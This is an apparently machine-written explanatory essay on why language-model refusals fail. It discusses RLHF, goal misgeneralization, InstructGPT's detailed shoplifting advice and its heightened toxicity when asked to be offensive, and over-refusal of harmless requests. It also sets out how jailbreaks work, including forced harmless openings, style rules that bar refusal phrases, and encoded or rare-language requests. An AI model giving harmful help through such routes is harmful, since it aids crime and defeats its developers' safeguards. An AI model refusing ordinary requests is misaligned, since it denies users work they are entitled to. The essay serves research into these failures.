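# Jailbreaks, harmful compliance and over-refusal as misgeneralized helpfulness in language models

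## How assistants are trained to help and to refuse

Language-model assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions and carry out written instructions. Their developers train them to be useful but to decline certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime. Users have found that they can get around a refusal by rewording the request or placing it in an unusual setting. Researchers call the altered request a jailbreak. Assistants also refuse some harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal.

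Developers can train a model on only a limited set of examples, so its behaviour on other inputs depends on how it generalizes from them. One explanation of jailbreaks is that helping generalizes to more kinds of input than refusing does. A model may then respond to an unusual request with its full ability to help but little tendency to refuse. Stronger forms of this explanation treat helpfulness as something like a goal, which the model learned instead of the more complicated one its developers intended.

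### From text predictor to assistant

An assistant starts out as a text predictor. In a stage called pretraining, developers feed a neural network an enormous body of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers inside the network, until it predicts the next word or word fragment well. The resulting model has wide knowledge and many skills, but it does not consistently answer questions or refuse requests. Given a question, it may continue with another question, because lists of questions are common in its training text.

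Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, people write good responses to sample requests, and developers train the model to imitate them. If some of these responses are polite refusals, the model learns to imitate those too.

Writing example answers is slow, and recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one, so developers also collect preferences. The model produces two responses to the same request, and a person picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a separate network that scores a response to a request, giving higher scores to responses people would probably choose. Some papers call it a preference model. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the assistant generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm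 changes the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. The whole method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

No one has to write down a rule for refusing in this process. Reinforcement learning treats a refusal like any other response, making it more likely only to the extent that it scores well. Human raters never see most of the responses that shape the assistant. The reward model scores those responses in their place, so its mistakes become part of the feedback.

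### Separate data for helping and for refusing

The AI company Anthropic described an early version of this process in detail in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022). The researchers treated helpfulness and harmlessness as separate qualities and collected comparisons for each. They mostly let crowdworkers decide what the two words meant. On the helpfulness task, workers chose the more helpful and honest response. The harmlessness task involved red teaming, which a later Anthropic paper, *Constitutional AI* (2022), describes as writing prompts likely to elicit harmful responses from the model.

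Anthropic then trained two kinds of assistant. One learned only from the helpfulness comparisons, and the other learned from both sets. Researchers call the first kind a helpful-only model because its training pushes it to comply with every request, including harmful ones. Bai and colleagues found the helpful-only models far easier to provoke into harmful output, while the models trained on both sets were much less harmful and still very helpful. Anthropic had to train the models to refuse because helpfulness training alone did not produce that tendency.

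Almost any task can supply a comparison about helpfulness, but harmlessness data of this kind contain only the attacks that crowdworkers thought of. The model's response to any other kind of attack depends on generalization alone. The order of training can also vary. *Constitutional AI* started from helpful-only models and then trained them to be harmless, so refusal there can be pictured as a layer added to a model that already helps with everything. This picture fits less well when developers train on both data sets at once.

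Helpfulness training is fine-tuning that rewards a model for following instructions and answering usefully. Refusal training is fine-tuning that rewards it for declining harmful requests. The two conflict when a request is dangerous, because a flat refusal is about the safest response and also about the least useful. Bai and colleagues wrote that the two aims "often stand in opposition to each other."

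In *Safe RLHF* (2023), annotators marked responses as harmful or harmless and ranked pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The two rankings can conflict for the same pair, as in the paper's example of a question about how to become a serial killer. A complete, well-organised answer should rank higher for helpfulness, while a refusal with a warning about the law should rank higher for harmlessness. A single vote for the "better" answer would have hidden this disagreement.

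Those results are from 2022 and 2023, on models that developers have since replaced, but the conflict persists. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compared reward models trained on helpfulness, on harmlessness and on a mixture, and found that optimising for both aims together still creates tension inside the reward model. Helpfulness-trained reward models did best on standard tests of helpfulness, but harmlessness-trained ones did better on tests that penalise answers which look helpful but are misleading or imprecise. Harmlessness training therefore seems to teach some things that a good helper needs, so the two aims may not be wholly opposed. The study measured only the models that score answers, so it doesn't show how much of the tension carries over into a finished assistant.

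### Two errors of one decision

For each request, an assistant in effect either helps or refuses, and its developer intended it to do one or the other. This gives four possible outcomes.

| | Assistant helps | Assistant refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | Harmful compliance | Intended refusal |
| **Harmless request** | Intended help | Over-refusal |

Harmful compliance means giving harmful help that a user asked for when the developer intended the assistant to refuse. For example, a developer may intend an assistant to refuse help with vandalism. If a user asks which tools would cut down a stop sign and the assistant lists them, that is harmful compliance, however the user phrased the question.

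A jailbreak is one way to cause the error. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) illustrates this with the stop-sign question, which GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, refused when asked plainly but answered after the researchers modified the request. The paper defines a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic response to a forbidden request by submitting a modified version of it, so failed attempts also count. A narrower definition is more useful for explaining why refusals fail. In this sense, a jailbreak is a reworded or recontextualized request that gets help the model refuses when asked plainly. If the model also answers the plain request, success with a reworded version doesn't show how far its refusals extend, because it may never have learned to refuse that request at all.

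Over-refusal, which some papers call exaggerated safety or false refusal, means declining a harmless request. OpenAI gives an example in its Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave. In the extract in Reason's *OpenAI* (2025), a user asks how scores on the SAT, an American college-entrance test, break down by students' ethnicity and parents' education. OpenAI wanted the model to look up the figures and give them, and it listed "Sorry, I can't assist with that" as a violation.

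Medical screening involves the same tradeoff. If doctors lower the threshold for a positive result, they catch more disease but also give more healthy people false alarms. Similarly, a developer who makes an assistant more cautious in general should expect it to refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones. But a model can also be bad at telling the two apart. If it reacts to alarming words with little regard to what the user is asking for, for instance, it will answer a disguised harmful request and refuse an innocent question that contains an alarming word. Changing the overall level of caution only trades one of these errors for the other. To reduce both, the developer has to make the model better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

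### What developers say they intend

An answer's place in the table depends on what the developer wanted, and the large developers now publish a good deal about what they want. OpenAI issued its current Model Spec on October 29, 2026. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, organises the guidance around underlying values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists these as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI calls the first of these the foundation. Newsroom America summarises harm minimization as respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions.

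Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, points out that these values often conflict. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old and found no change to the red lines and no fundamental change to the chain of command, which is OpenAI's ranking of instructions. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* give the order adopted in September 2025 as root, system, developer, user, guideline, and nothing in a conversation can override a root rule. The company's own rules therefore outrank those of the businesses that build on its models, which in turn outrank the user's.

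In the Spec of October 2025, OpenAI (2025) described harmful instructions as "a direct conflict between empowering the user and preventing harm." It said the model should obey users and developers except where an instruction falls into specific categories that require refusal or safe completion. The current edition probably works in much the same way, since Mowshowitz found the basic hierarchy intact. A model that had thoroughly learned to help by default, but had learned the exceptions only patchily, would look right on nearly every request.

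OpenAI also treats needless refusal as a problem. In February 2025, *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) committed the company to users' freedom to explore, debate and create "without arbitrary restrictions", while keeping guardrails against real harm. In September 2025, OpenAI changed its preferred style of refusal to safe completion, in which the model gives what help it safely can and withholds the rest. It expected this to make responses near safety boundaries more helpful and transparent. It also promoted a March 2026 model update partly for reducing "unnecessary dead ends" and caveats. OpenAI does not say in any of these statements how many needless refusals it would accept to prevent one harmful answer.

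Anthropic's counterpart is a written constitution for Claude. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* describes the approach as using written principles to guide the model's behaviour and make the values behind it more transparent. Mowshowitz sees the two companies' styles diverging, with OpenAI setting rules of action and Anthropic emphasising character and virtue. Someone counting errors under a rule can check whether a request fell into a forbidden category, but under a standard of character they have to judge whether a decent and sensible agent would have helped, and careful people will sometimes disagree about that.

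Safe completion also makes failures harder to count. Wei and colleagues scored any on-topic response to a forbidden request as a bad outcome, without grading how accurate or detailed it was. A developer who now wants partial, safe help on delicate subjects would not count every such response as a failure.

A model that departs from its developer's published intentions has not necessarily generalized badly from its training. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to Newsroom America. A model may predate the text it is judged against. Or the raters and the reward model may have rewarded something the text forbids, in which case the fault lies in the feedback.

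### Ways for training to go wrong

The distinction between bad feedback and bad generalization comes from research on many kinds of AI systems, and its clearest illustration does not involve language. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in a simulated three-dimensional world that must visit coloured spheres in the right order. The order changes each episode, and the agent is not given it in advance. During training, an expert bot visits the spheres in the correct order alongside the agent. The agent earns reward only for visiting correct spheres, and it learns to do so by following the bot.

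The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that always takes a wrong order. The agent still followed it and kept collecting penalties, even though it could observe its own past rewards. It steered around the obstacles as skilfully as before. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation despite correct feedback in training. The intended goal was to visit the spheres in the right order, but the agent behaved as if its goal were to follow its partner. As long as the partner was an expert, nobody could have distinguished these two goals by looking at the score.

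In another test, the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, and it got stuck near the edge of the map. This is capability misgeneralization, in which a system loses competence in a new situation and so fails at any goal. It was less damaging than following the bad guide, which left the agent with a reward well below zero. An agent that does nothing or moves at random usually ends with a reward of zero or one.

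Specification gaming is unwanted behaviour that the training feedback encouraged because the designers specified the wrong thing. If the designers had rewarded the agent for staying close to its partner, then following a bad guide would have been specification gaming, but they did not make that mistake in the actual experiment.

These definitions require less than the word "goal" can suggest. Shah and colleagues ask only whether a system's behaviour is consistent with pursuing some task well, not whether the system contains a desire or an inner representation of the goal. Their formal criteria do require that the system could have achieved the intended goal in the new situation.

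Applied to assistants, the definitions distinguish failures that look alike from the outside. If a model responds to a strangely formatted request with gibberish, its capabilities have failed. If it gives harmful help because raters preferred answers that looked helpful, even when the questions were dangerous, the feedback rewarded the harm. Goal misgeneralization is a possible explanation only when the feedback was right and the model is able to refuse but competently helps instead.

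### Three versions of the claim

The idea that jailbreaks arise from models generalizing helpfulness too broadly can mean several things, and readers can easily mistake evidence of a weaker version for evidence of a stronger one.

The most modest reading is that a model can understand and answer more kinds of input than its refusals cover. To support this, a researcher needs only to find inputs on which the model remains competent but refuses less than it does when asked plainly. It doesn't matter where the competence comes from, and pretraining could have supplied all of it.

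A stronger claim is that the trained tendency to follow instructions and answer usefully extends to unusual inputs, and extends further than the trained tendency to refuse. A successful jailbreak cannot establish this, because a model trained only to predict text might also produce the harmful answer as a likely continuation of the prompt. To test the claim, researchers have to vary the training, for example by comparing models that share the same pretraining but differ in the amount of helpfulness training.

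The strongest claim is that the model has learned helpfulness as its goal. Its refusals would then be exceptions learned from particular training examples, and outside the range of those examples it would follow the goal. This claim includes the weaker ones and also requires that the model's behaviour be coherent across many situations, that the training feedback was correct, and that the model could have refused in the cases where it helped. Over-refusal is a problem for this claim, because a model whose goal was simply to help would have no reason to refuse a question about SAT scores. A defender can answer that refusal training has also generalized too far and sometimes overrides the goal, but then helpfulness explains only part of the model's behaviour, and the defender has to specify which part.

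## An early case: InstructGPT's answers to harmful questions

Researchers first described harmful compliance as misgeneralized helpfulness because of an answer InstructGPT gave about shoplifting. OpenAI researchers asked it directly, with no jailbreak, how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, and it gave detailed advice.

InstructGPT was a fine-tuned version of GPT-3, OpenAI's text predictor. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the InstructGPT models followed users' intentions much better than GPT-3 and were also more truthful and less toxic. OpenAI made them the default language models in its API, the service outside developers use to access its models.

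In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tried to make GPT-3 helpful, honest and harmless. They hired about 40 contractors ("labelers") to write sample answers and rank the models' outputs, and then applied RLHF. The largest InstructGPT was fine-tuned from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, so differences between the two come from the fine-tuning.

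GPT-3 responded to the shoplifting question with more questions, including one about getting out of paying for a car, as though continuing a list. InstructGPT warned that no method was guaranteed, then gave a long paragraph of tactics. The researchers chose the question because it showed this behaviour, but they did not hand-pick the outputs. The example shows that InstructGPT could answer this way, but not how often it did.

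GPT-3's response wasn't a refusal either. Fine-tuning supplied the habit of answering.

### The formal criteria

Shah and colleagues included the shoplifting answer in their paper on goal misgeneralization, under the heading "Possible example". In their account, training searches for parameter values that make a network score well on the training data. Two sets of values may both score well there but make the network behave differently on new inputs. Which set training finds depends on the network's built-in tendencies and on chance, such as the random values its parameters started from.

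To count as an example in their paper, a case had to meet three conditions. The developers must have trained the model to behave well in the training setting, and it must then behave badly in deployment without further tuning. It must remain visibly capable in deployment. An observer must also be able to attribute some goal to it, meaning that it performs close to optimally on some non-trivial task in deployment.

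Shah and colleagues provisionally define a model as capable of a task in some setting if someone could tune it to do the task well there quickly, compared with teaching it from scratch. Tuning might mean a better prompt or a little extra fine-tuning. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if an observer can view the behaviour, without further tuning, as performing that task well. A goal in this sense is a capability that the model displays without tuning, and several goals may fit the same behaviour. This definition borrows from the intentional stance in philosophy, which explains a system by treating it as if it had aims, so the model doesn't need to represent a goal internally.

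Goal misgeneralization requires a model that is capable of the intended goal in the new setting but behaves in a way that fits a different goal. For InstructGPT, Shah and colleagues describe the intended goal as being helpful, truthful and harmless, and the misgeneralized goal as being informative, even when harmful. The model kept its ability to answer questions and use correct grammar.

The shoplifting answer clearly shows those capabilities. It is harder to establish from a single output whether InstructGPT was also capable of the intended goal, which here was probably to decline. Ouyang and colleagues thought their techniques could also teach a model to refuse certain instructions. OpenAI later trained ChatGPT by the same methods, with slight differences in how it collected data, and GPT-4 refused the plain stop-sign question. These facts suggest only indirectly that InstructGPT could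 have been quickly tuned to refuse, because none of them comes from a test of such tuning on InstructGPT itself.

### A training set of mostly innocent questions

Shah and colleagues speculated that OpenAI had not fine-tuned InstructGPT much on harmful questions. A model whose goal is to give informative answers behaves the same on innocent questions as one whose goal is to give informative answers only when they are harmless. If nearly all the training questions were innocent, both goals fitted the data about equally well, and nothing in the feedback favoured the second, more complicated goal.

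The published figures on the training data give this conjecture some support. Labelers marked 0.9% of the prompts used for supervised training as containing sensitive content, and 6.9% of those used to train the reward model. These shares are approximate because OpenAI did not annotate every prompt for every property. "Sensitive" is also only a rough proxy for "harmful". When OpenAI screened its labelers, it counted as sensitive any text that could arouse strong negative feelings, including political and sexual material that a model need not refuse, so requests for help with a crime presumably made up an even smaller share.

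There is better evidence that instruction following spread well beyond its training data. OpenAI estimated that at least 96% of the data was in English, yet InstructGPT could write a short story in French when asked in French, and it answered questions about computer code more reliably than GPT-3. When asked in Swedish for a similar story, it wrote one mostly in English. Ouyang and colleagues did not measure these abilities systematically, but they took them as a sign that the model had generalized the notion of following instructions. They welcomed this because supervising a model on every task would be too expensive. A habit of answering questions would extend to questions about theft in the same way.

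InstructGPT also tended to accept false premises in questions. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the training set held few questions with false premises and that the model generalized poorly to them. Shah and colleagues explained the shoplifting answer similarly. But the model also hedged too much on simple questions, which Ouyang and colleagues suspected was due to the feedback. They had told labelers to reward epistemic humility, and the labelers may have rewarded vagueness along with it. Since one round of training could evidently produce both kinds of fault, the shoplifting answer might have come from either poor generalization or flawed feedback.

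### What OpenAI told the labelers

Shah and colleagues raised this difficulty themselves. OpenAI told labelers to prioritize helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness when labeling the training data. For the final evaluations, it had them put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about".

The published excerpt of the instructions comes from the final evaluations. Its examples of harmless behaviour include not "promoting illegal activity". Labelers could favour an output that was slightly less truthful or harmless if it was much more helpful and the task was outside high-stakes fields such as medical or legal advice. In borderline cases they were to ask themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. A labeler following these rules would probably have marked the shoplifting answer down. The excerpt is good evidence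 of what OpenAI wanted, but the labelers whose choices trained the model followed a different order of priorities.

Shah and colleagues distinguish three kinds of objective. The ideal objective is what the designers have in mind, the design objective is what they use to build the system, and the revealed objective is whatever best describes the system's behaviour. A gap between the ideal and design objectives produces specification gaming, and a gap between the design and revealed objectives produces goal misgeneralization. By OpenAI's own account, its ideal objective for InstructGPT put harmlessness above helpfulness, while its design objective put helpfulness first. The first gap therefore existed, but it is uncertain whether it was wide enough to explain the shoplifting answer without goal misgeneralization.

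Ouyang and colleagues attributed the answer to prioritizing helpfulness in the training data. They also wrote that when a user requests a potentially harmful response, "we allow our model to generate these outputs", and they left refusals to later work. Part of their reason was that harm depends on context, since someone might want toxic text to train a filter against it. They also foresaw that a model trained to refuse might over-generalize and turn down innocuous instructions.

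In the meantime, OpenAI relied on protections outside the model. It committed to reviewing applications before they went live, providing content filters and monitoring for misuse. At the time of release, Jan Leike, one of the InstructGPT researchers, acknowledged in VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls out new text-generating models that it claims are less toxic* that the model could still be susceptible to misuse if someone instructed it to give bad advice.

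InstructGPT was therefore close to a helpful-only model. It's doubtful that its answer counts as harmful compliance in the strict sense, which requires that the developer intended the model to refuse. OpenAI wanted a harmless model eventually but had chosen not to train this one to refuse.

### Would labelers have preferred a polite refusal?

To settle the matter, Shah and colleagues would need to know how labelers would have reacted to a polite refusal. Their test is counterfactual because labelers could rank only the responses they were shown. Most of those responses came from models trained to imitate sample answers, and few of the sample prompts were sensitive, so labelers probably saw few refusals of harmful requests.

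If labelers would have preferred a refusal, the standard behind their feedback was sound, and the model failed to extend it to a kind of question that was rare in its training data. This is goal misgeneralization, provided the model was capable of refusing. The natural remedy is to add harmful questions to the training data and have labelers judge the answers by the same standard.

If labelers would have preferred the shoplifting tips, the model generalized as its feedback encouraged, and the case is specification gaming. Adding harmful questions to the training data would then make the problem worse, since labelers would reward more such answers. OpenAI would first have to change the labelers' instructions.

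The third possibility is that labelers would have disagreed. One InstructGPT researcher privately told Shah and colleagues that they guessed this was the case, and that rewards for informative answers to harmful questions were probably quite noisy, with some labelers favouring the harmful answer and others not. Other evidence also makes disagreement plausible. OpenAI had screened its labelers for their ability to spot sensitive material and then told them to put helpfulness first. Across all tasks, labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. To save money, OpenAI had a single labeler judge most comparisons, so on a divisive question the recorded preference depended on which labeler saw it.

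The mathematics of the reward model shows what a split might do. Ouyang and colleagues trained it so that the difference between two responses' scores represents the log odds that a labeler will prefer one to the other. If a share p of labelers would choose the shoplifting answer over a refusal, a reward model that fitted their choices perfectly would satisfy

r(answer) − r(refusal) = log(p / (1 − p)).

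When the vote is evenly split, both responses get the same reward, so the model's behaviour depends on what it learned from other questions, which was mostly to answer. This looks much like goal misgeneralization, although the definition requires correct feedback, and a tied vote hardly counts as correct.

If 60% of labelers instead favour the answer, the difference in reward is about 0.4. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to increase its reward, with a penalty for drifting from its supervised version, which OpenAI weighted at 0.02. If training with these two terms reached its theoretical optimum, it would multiply the odds of answering by e raised to the power 0.4/0.02, or e²⁰, which is several hundred million. Real training stops far short of that, OpenAI also mixed in ordinary text, and no reward model fits each question separately. Still, the calculation shows how a slight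 majority among labelers could lead the model to answer almost every time. If labelers leaned even modestly towards answering, specification gaming would be the better description.

Ouyang and colleagues did not report labelers' preferences on harmful questions separately, so outsiders cannot tell which possibility is right. Shah and colleagues concluded that it was "still unclear" whether the case was goal misgeneralization.

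### Requests for toxic text

Ouyang and colleagues also ran a larger test of what InstructGPT did when asked to behave badly. They had the models complete 5,000 sentence openings, ranging from mild to highly toxic, from a public dataset called RealToxicityPrompts. The models received either no further instruction, a request for respectful text, or a request for biased and offensive text. An automatic tool, the Perspective API, scored the completions, with higher numbers meaning more toxic. These are the averages for the models with 175 billion parameters. The middle column is a version of GPT-3 trained to imitate labelers' sample answers, without reinforcement learning.

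| Instruction | GPT-3 | Supervised training only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

InstructGPT was about as toxic as GPT-3 when given no instruction. It was less toxic than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, which human raters confirmed, and much more toxic when asked to be offensive. Fine-tuning had made the model more responsive to both kinds of instruction, as would be expected if it had learned to follow instructions but had learned little about which ones to decline.

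The supervised model responded far less to the offensive instruction, so most of the increase seems to have come from reinforcement learning on labelers' preferences. However, in the human ratings, which did not cover the offensive instruction, the supervised model's completions were the least toxic but also the least natural continuations, and Ouyang and colleagues thought they might be very short or degenerate. The effect also varied with model size. At 6 billion parameters, InstructGPT scored 0.512 on the offensive instruction against GPT-3's 0.261, while at 1.3 billion the two were almost level.

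These results make the goal that Shah and colleagues proposed, being informative, look too narrow. An offensive completion informs nobody, so a model with that goal would have no particular reason to write one. A goal of doing what the instruction asks fits both the insults and the shoplifting tips. Ouyang and colleagues similarly suggested that the models' greatest limitation was perhaps that they usually follow the user's instruction even if harm could result. But the toxicity scores don't show where the fault lay, because the feedback behind them came from the same labelers, with the same order of priorities.

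### How later work used the case

Other researchers who took up the example gave the doubt less prominence. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argue that future AI systems could learn goals that conflict with human interests. They describe an agent in a toy environment that kept collecting keys when it no longer had enough boxes to open, then cite InstructGPT as a "speculative larger-scale example" of goal misgeneralization. According to their summary, Shah and colleagues conjectured that InstructGPT's competent answers to questions its developers did not intend it to answer came from goal misgeneralization rather than misspecified rewards.

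The words "speculative" and "conjecturing" keep some of the original caution, but the summary omits the instruction to put helpfulness first, which was the main reason for doubt. It also assumes that OpenAI did not intend the model to answer such questions, although Ouyang and colleagues had said they allowed it to.

Ngo and colleagues cared about the distinction because methods that usually improve generalization might do harm if a system has the wrong goal. They imagine a system that plans by predicting the results of its actions and then scoring those results. Better predictions would make it more competent, but if its scoring were biased, they could also make it pursue the wrong outcome more effectively. Their larger argument concerns systems that consistently choose behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to favoured outcomes. InstructGPT's answer is not evidence of that kind of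 planning. At most, it meets the looser standard of Shah and colleagues, which is based only on behaviour.

Shah and colleagues built many of their examples to display goal misgeneralization, and they acknowledged that such examples provide little evidence of how likely it is in practice. InstructGPT was one of two examples they found rather than built, but OpenAI had picked the shoplifting question to illustrate a known weakness, so it is no more representative. The case makes it credible that a model tuned mainly on innocent questions could learn to answer harmful ones too. Estimating how often this explains harmful compliance would require many harmful questions and some knowledge of how the people giving feedback would have judged a refusal to each.

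## Two theories of why refusals fail

OpenAI had not trained InstructGPT to refuse, so the model's shoplifting answer cannot explain why users could still get harmful help from later assistants that were trained to refuse. Wei and colleagues offered two explanations in 2023. In the first, which they call competing objectives, a prompt makes refusing conflict with the model's training to follow instructions and to continue text fluently. In the second, mismatched generalization, a request takes a form that the model understands but that its refusal training did not cover.

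The researchers used both theories to design new jailbreaks and took the jailbreaks' success as support. This is fairly weak evidence, since a jailbreak can work for reasons other than the one that inspired it. A good theory should also predict which changes to the prompt or the training would restore the refusal.

### Competing objectives

Developers train an assistant to predict text, to follow instructions and to decline harmful requests. When a user asks plainly for help with a crime, the model can decline in fluent prose, and refusing conflicts little with its other training goals. Wei and colleagues describe prompts that increase this conflict. Some ask the model to begin with harmless-looking words that a refusal would rarely follow in ordinary text. Others set style rules that exclude the usual refusal phrases.

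The explanation is that a model follows an instruction about how to open or style its response because the instruction is innocuous in itself, and developers penalize models for refusing innocuous instructions. The model has then begun a text whose most likely continuation is an answer, and its pretraining favours continuing over abruptly switching to a refusal.

If this is right, the content of the added instruction should matter. Refusals should return if a researcher replaces the opening with one that a refusal could naturally follow, or reverses the style rules so that they invite an apology. Wei and colleagues made both changes when testing GPT-4, and the altered prompts worked less often as jailbreaks. If an irrelevant instruction of the same length had worked equally well, that would have counted against the theory, because the conflict would have had no effect.

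### The objective and its optimum

To say what competes with what, Wei and colleagues point to the training objective of InstructGPT, on which they say GPT-4 was based. Ouyang and colleagues trained the model to make this quantity as large as possible:

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ] + γ E[ log π(z) ]

- x is a prompt, y is a response the model generates to it, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that response.
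- π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives the response.
- π₀(y | x) is the probability that a fixed reference model gives it. For InstructGPT the reference was the supervised version.
- β is the weight of the penalty for leaving the reference model.
- z is a passage of ordinary text from the pretraining data, and γ is the weight of the term that rewards predicting it well.
- E stands for an average, over prompts and responses in the first term and over passages in the last.

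The logarithm is positive when the model has become more likely than the reference model to give a response. Its average over the model's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. OpenAI included the penalty to keep the model from exploiting the reward model's mistakes. It added the pretraining term because reinforcement learning had made the model worse at some standard language tests. The objective has no separate term for safety, so a preference for refusing has to enter through r.

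Ouyang and colleagues also trained versions with γ set to zero. For these, the best possible behaviour on any one prompt has a simple form. Imagine moving a sliver of probability from one response to another. At the optimum no such move can improve the total, so an extra sliver must be worth the same wherever it goes. Its worth on a response y is r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) − β. Setting this equal for a refusal and an answer, and leaving out the prompt x to save space, gives

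r(refusal) − β log(π(refusal) / π₀(refusal)) = r(answer) − β log(π(answer) / π₀(answer)).

Rearranging gives

log(π(refusal) / π(answer)) = log(π₀(refusal) / π₀(answer)) + (r(refusal) − r(answer)) / β.

The left side, the trained model's log-odds of refusing, equals the reference model's log-odds plus the difference in reward divided by the penalty weight. The formula also holds for the total probabilities of refusing and answering, summed over all wordings, if all refusals share one reward and all answers share another.

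This is a standard result. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the equivalent statement that the optimum multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(r/β) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. *EXACT* (2026) includes a full derivation and a proof that the optimum is unique. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the reference model as a prior belief about which response is right and the reward as evidence that updates it. On this reading, a competing-objectives jailbreak changes the prior but not the evidence.

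Suppose the reward term (the reward difference divided by β) is 4.6 in favour of refusing. If the reference model is equally likely to refuse or answer, its log-odds of refusing are 0, and the trained model's are 4.6. The trained model's odds of refusing are e^4.6, or about 99 to 1, so it refuses about 99% of the time.

Now suppose the context makes a refusal so unnatural that the reference model's odds of refusing fall to 1 in 1,000. Its log-odds are about −6.9. Adding the same 4.6 gives −2.3, which is odds of about 1 to 10, so the model refuses only about 9% of the time, even though the reward for refusing has not changed. The same formula applies partway through a response, so the context that makes a refusal unnatural can be an opening the model has just written.

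Instruction following can also weaken the reward term. If a refusal would break an innocuous instruction, the reward model may score it lower. If that halved the reward term to 2.3, the model would still refuse about 91% of the time from even reference odds, but only about 1% of the time from odds of 1 in 1,000. In this example, the loss of reward matters much more when the context also discourages refusing.

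The formula also implies that this kind of training never removes a response completely, because multiplying a positive probability by e^(r/β) leaves it positive. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) similarly proves, within its own framework, that if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, some prompt can trigger it, and longer prompts can do so with higher probability. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, reach a similar conclusion by dividing a prompt into a concept, such as the dangerous thing the user wants explained, and a query, the wording around it. In their model, a jailbreak changes only the query. They prove a lower bound on its probability of success, assuming that safety training leaves the harmful explanations learned in pretraining among the possible outputs. These proofs make it unsurprising that jailbreaks exist,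 but they don't explain why particular short, readable ones work. Neither proof assumes that the model was trained to be helpful.

### What the formula assumes

The derivation assumes that training reached the optimum on the prompt in question. In practice, users send prompts that developers did not train on. Even on the training prompts, many algorithms in use optimise only an approximation to this objective, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes.

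InstructGPT's settings show how much depends on this assumption. When a context makes refusals 1,000 times less likely than answers under the reference model, the reward term has to rise from 4.6 to about 11.5 to restore 99% refusal. At the optimum, with OpenAI's β of 0.02, a reward difference of 0.23 would be enough, which corresponds to about 56% of labelers preferring the refusal.

A real jailbreak might cut the odds far more than that, and other models may have had a heavier penalty. But if labelers clearly prefer refusals, more likely training never got close to the optimum on such prompts, or the reward model would have scored responses to them wrongly. Either would be a failure to generalize, by the model in the first case and by the reward model in the second. The conflict Wei and colleagues describe may be real and still cause failures mainly on prompts that refusal training did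 not cover.

The pretraining term rewards the model for predicting ordinary documents, few of which look like a jailbreak. It therefore affects how the model responds to a jailbreak mainly through parameters that the two kinds of text share, and no formula for a single prompt can capture that effect.

### Mismatched generalization

Pretraining uses far more data, and more varied data, than refusal training, so a model learns abilities that its refusal training doesn't cover. Wei and colleagues' main example is a standard way of encoding text as strings of letters and digits. They suggest that large models learn to read the encoding during pretraining and learn to follow instructions written in it, but that refusal training probably includes few or no encoded requests. The model then responds to an encoded request as it would to any other instruction. Rare languages, unusual output formats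 and long lists of unrelated tasks can create the same gap.

The theory predicts that a model that cannot read the encoding will respond with confusion, while one that can read it will help, even if both refuse the plain request. Wei and colleagues saw roughly this pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The theory would be hard to defend if refusals carried over without further training to every form of input the model could understand, or if a model kept helping with requests in a form that its refusal training had covered thoroughly.

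A developer could test which account is right by adding many examples of one type of jailbreak to the training data while rewarding refusals no more strongly than before. If the cause is a gap in coverage, the jailbreak should stop working. If the cause is a conflict that persists at the optimum, the added examples should make little difference until the developer raises the reward for refusing or lowers the penalty for it. Wei and colleagues could not run such a test because they had no access to the training of GPT-4 or Claude, and they acknowledged that they were limited to "indirect confirmation" of their hypotheses.

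Many jailbreaks use both mechanisms. An elaborate fictional setting gives the model instructions that conflict with refusing and makes the request unlike anything in the refusal training data.

### Two rules that fit the same data

A model can learn the wrong rule from correctly labeled training data. Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 requests, 900 harmless and 100 harmful, and labels them all correctly. Every harmful request states its purpose in plain words such as "steal" or "poison", and no harmless request contains such words.

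One rule that fits these data is to refuse whenever helping would foreseeably cause harm. Another is to refuse whatever resembles the requests the model was trained to refuse, which here means requests with alarming words. Both rules get all 1,000 requests right and give different answers only on later ones, so the feedback doesn't favor either.

| Later request | Refuse foreseeable harm | Refuse what resembles the training refusals |
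|---|---|---|
| Harmful, plainly worded | Refuses | Refuses |
| Harmless, ordinary | Helps | Helps |
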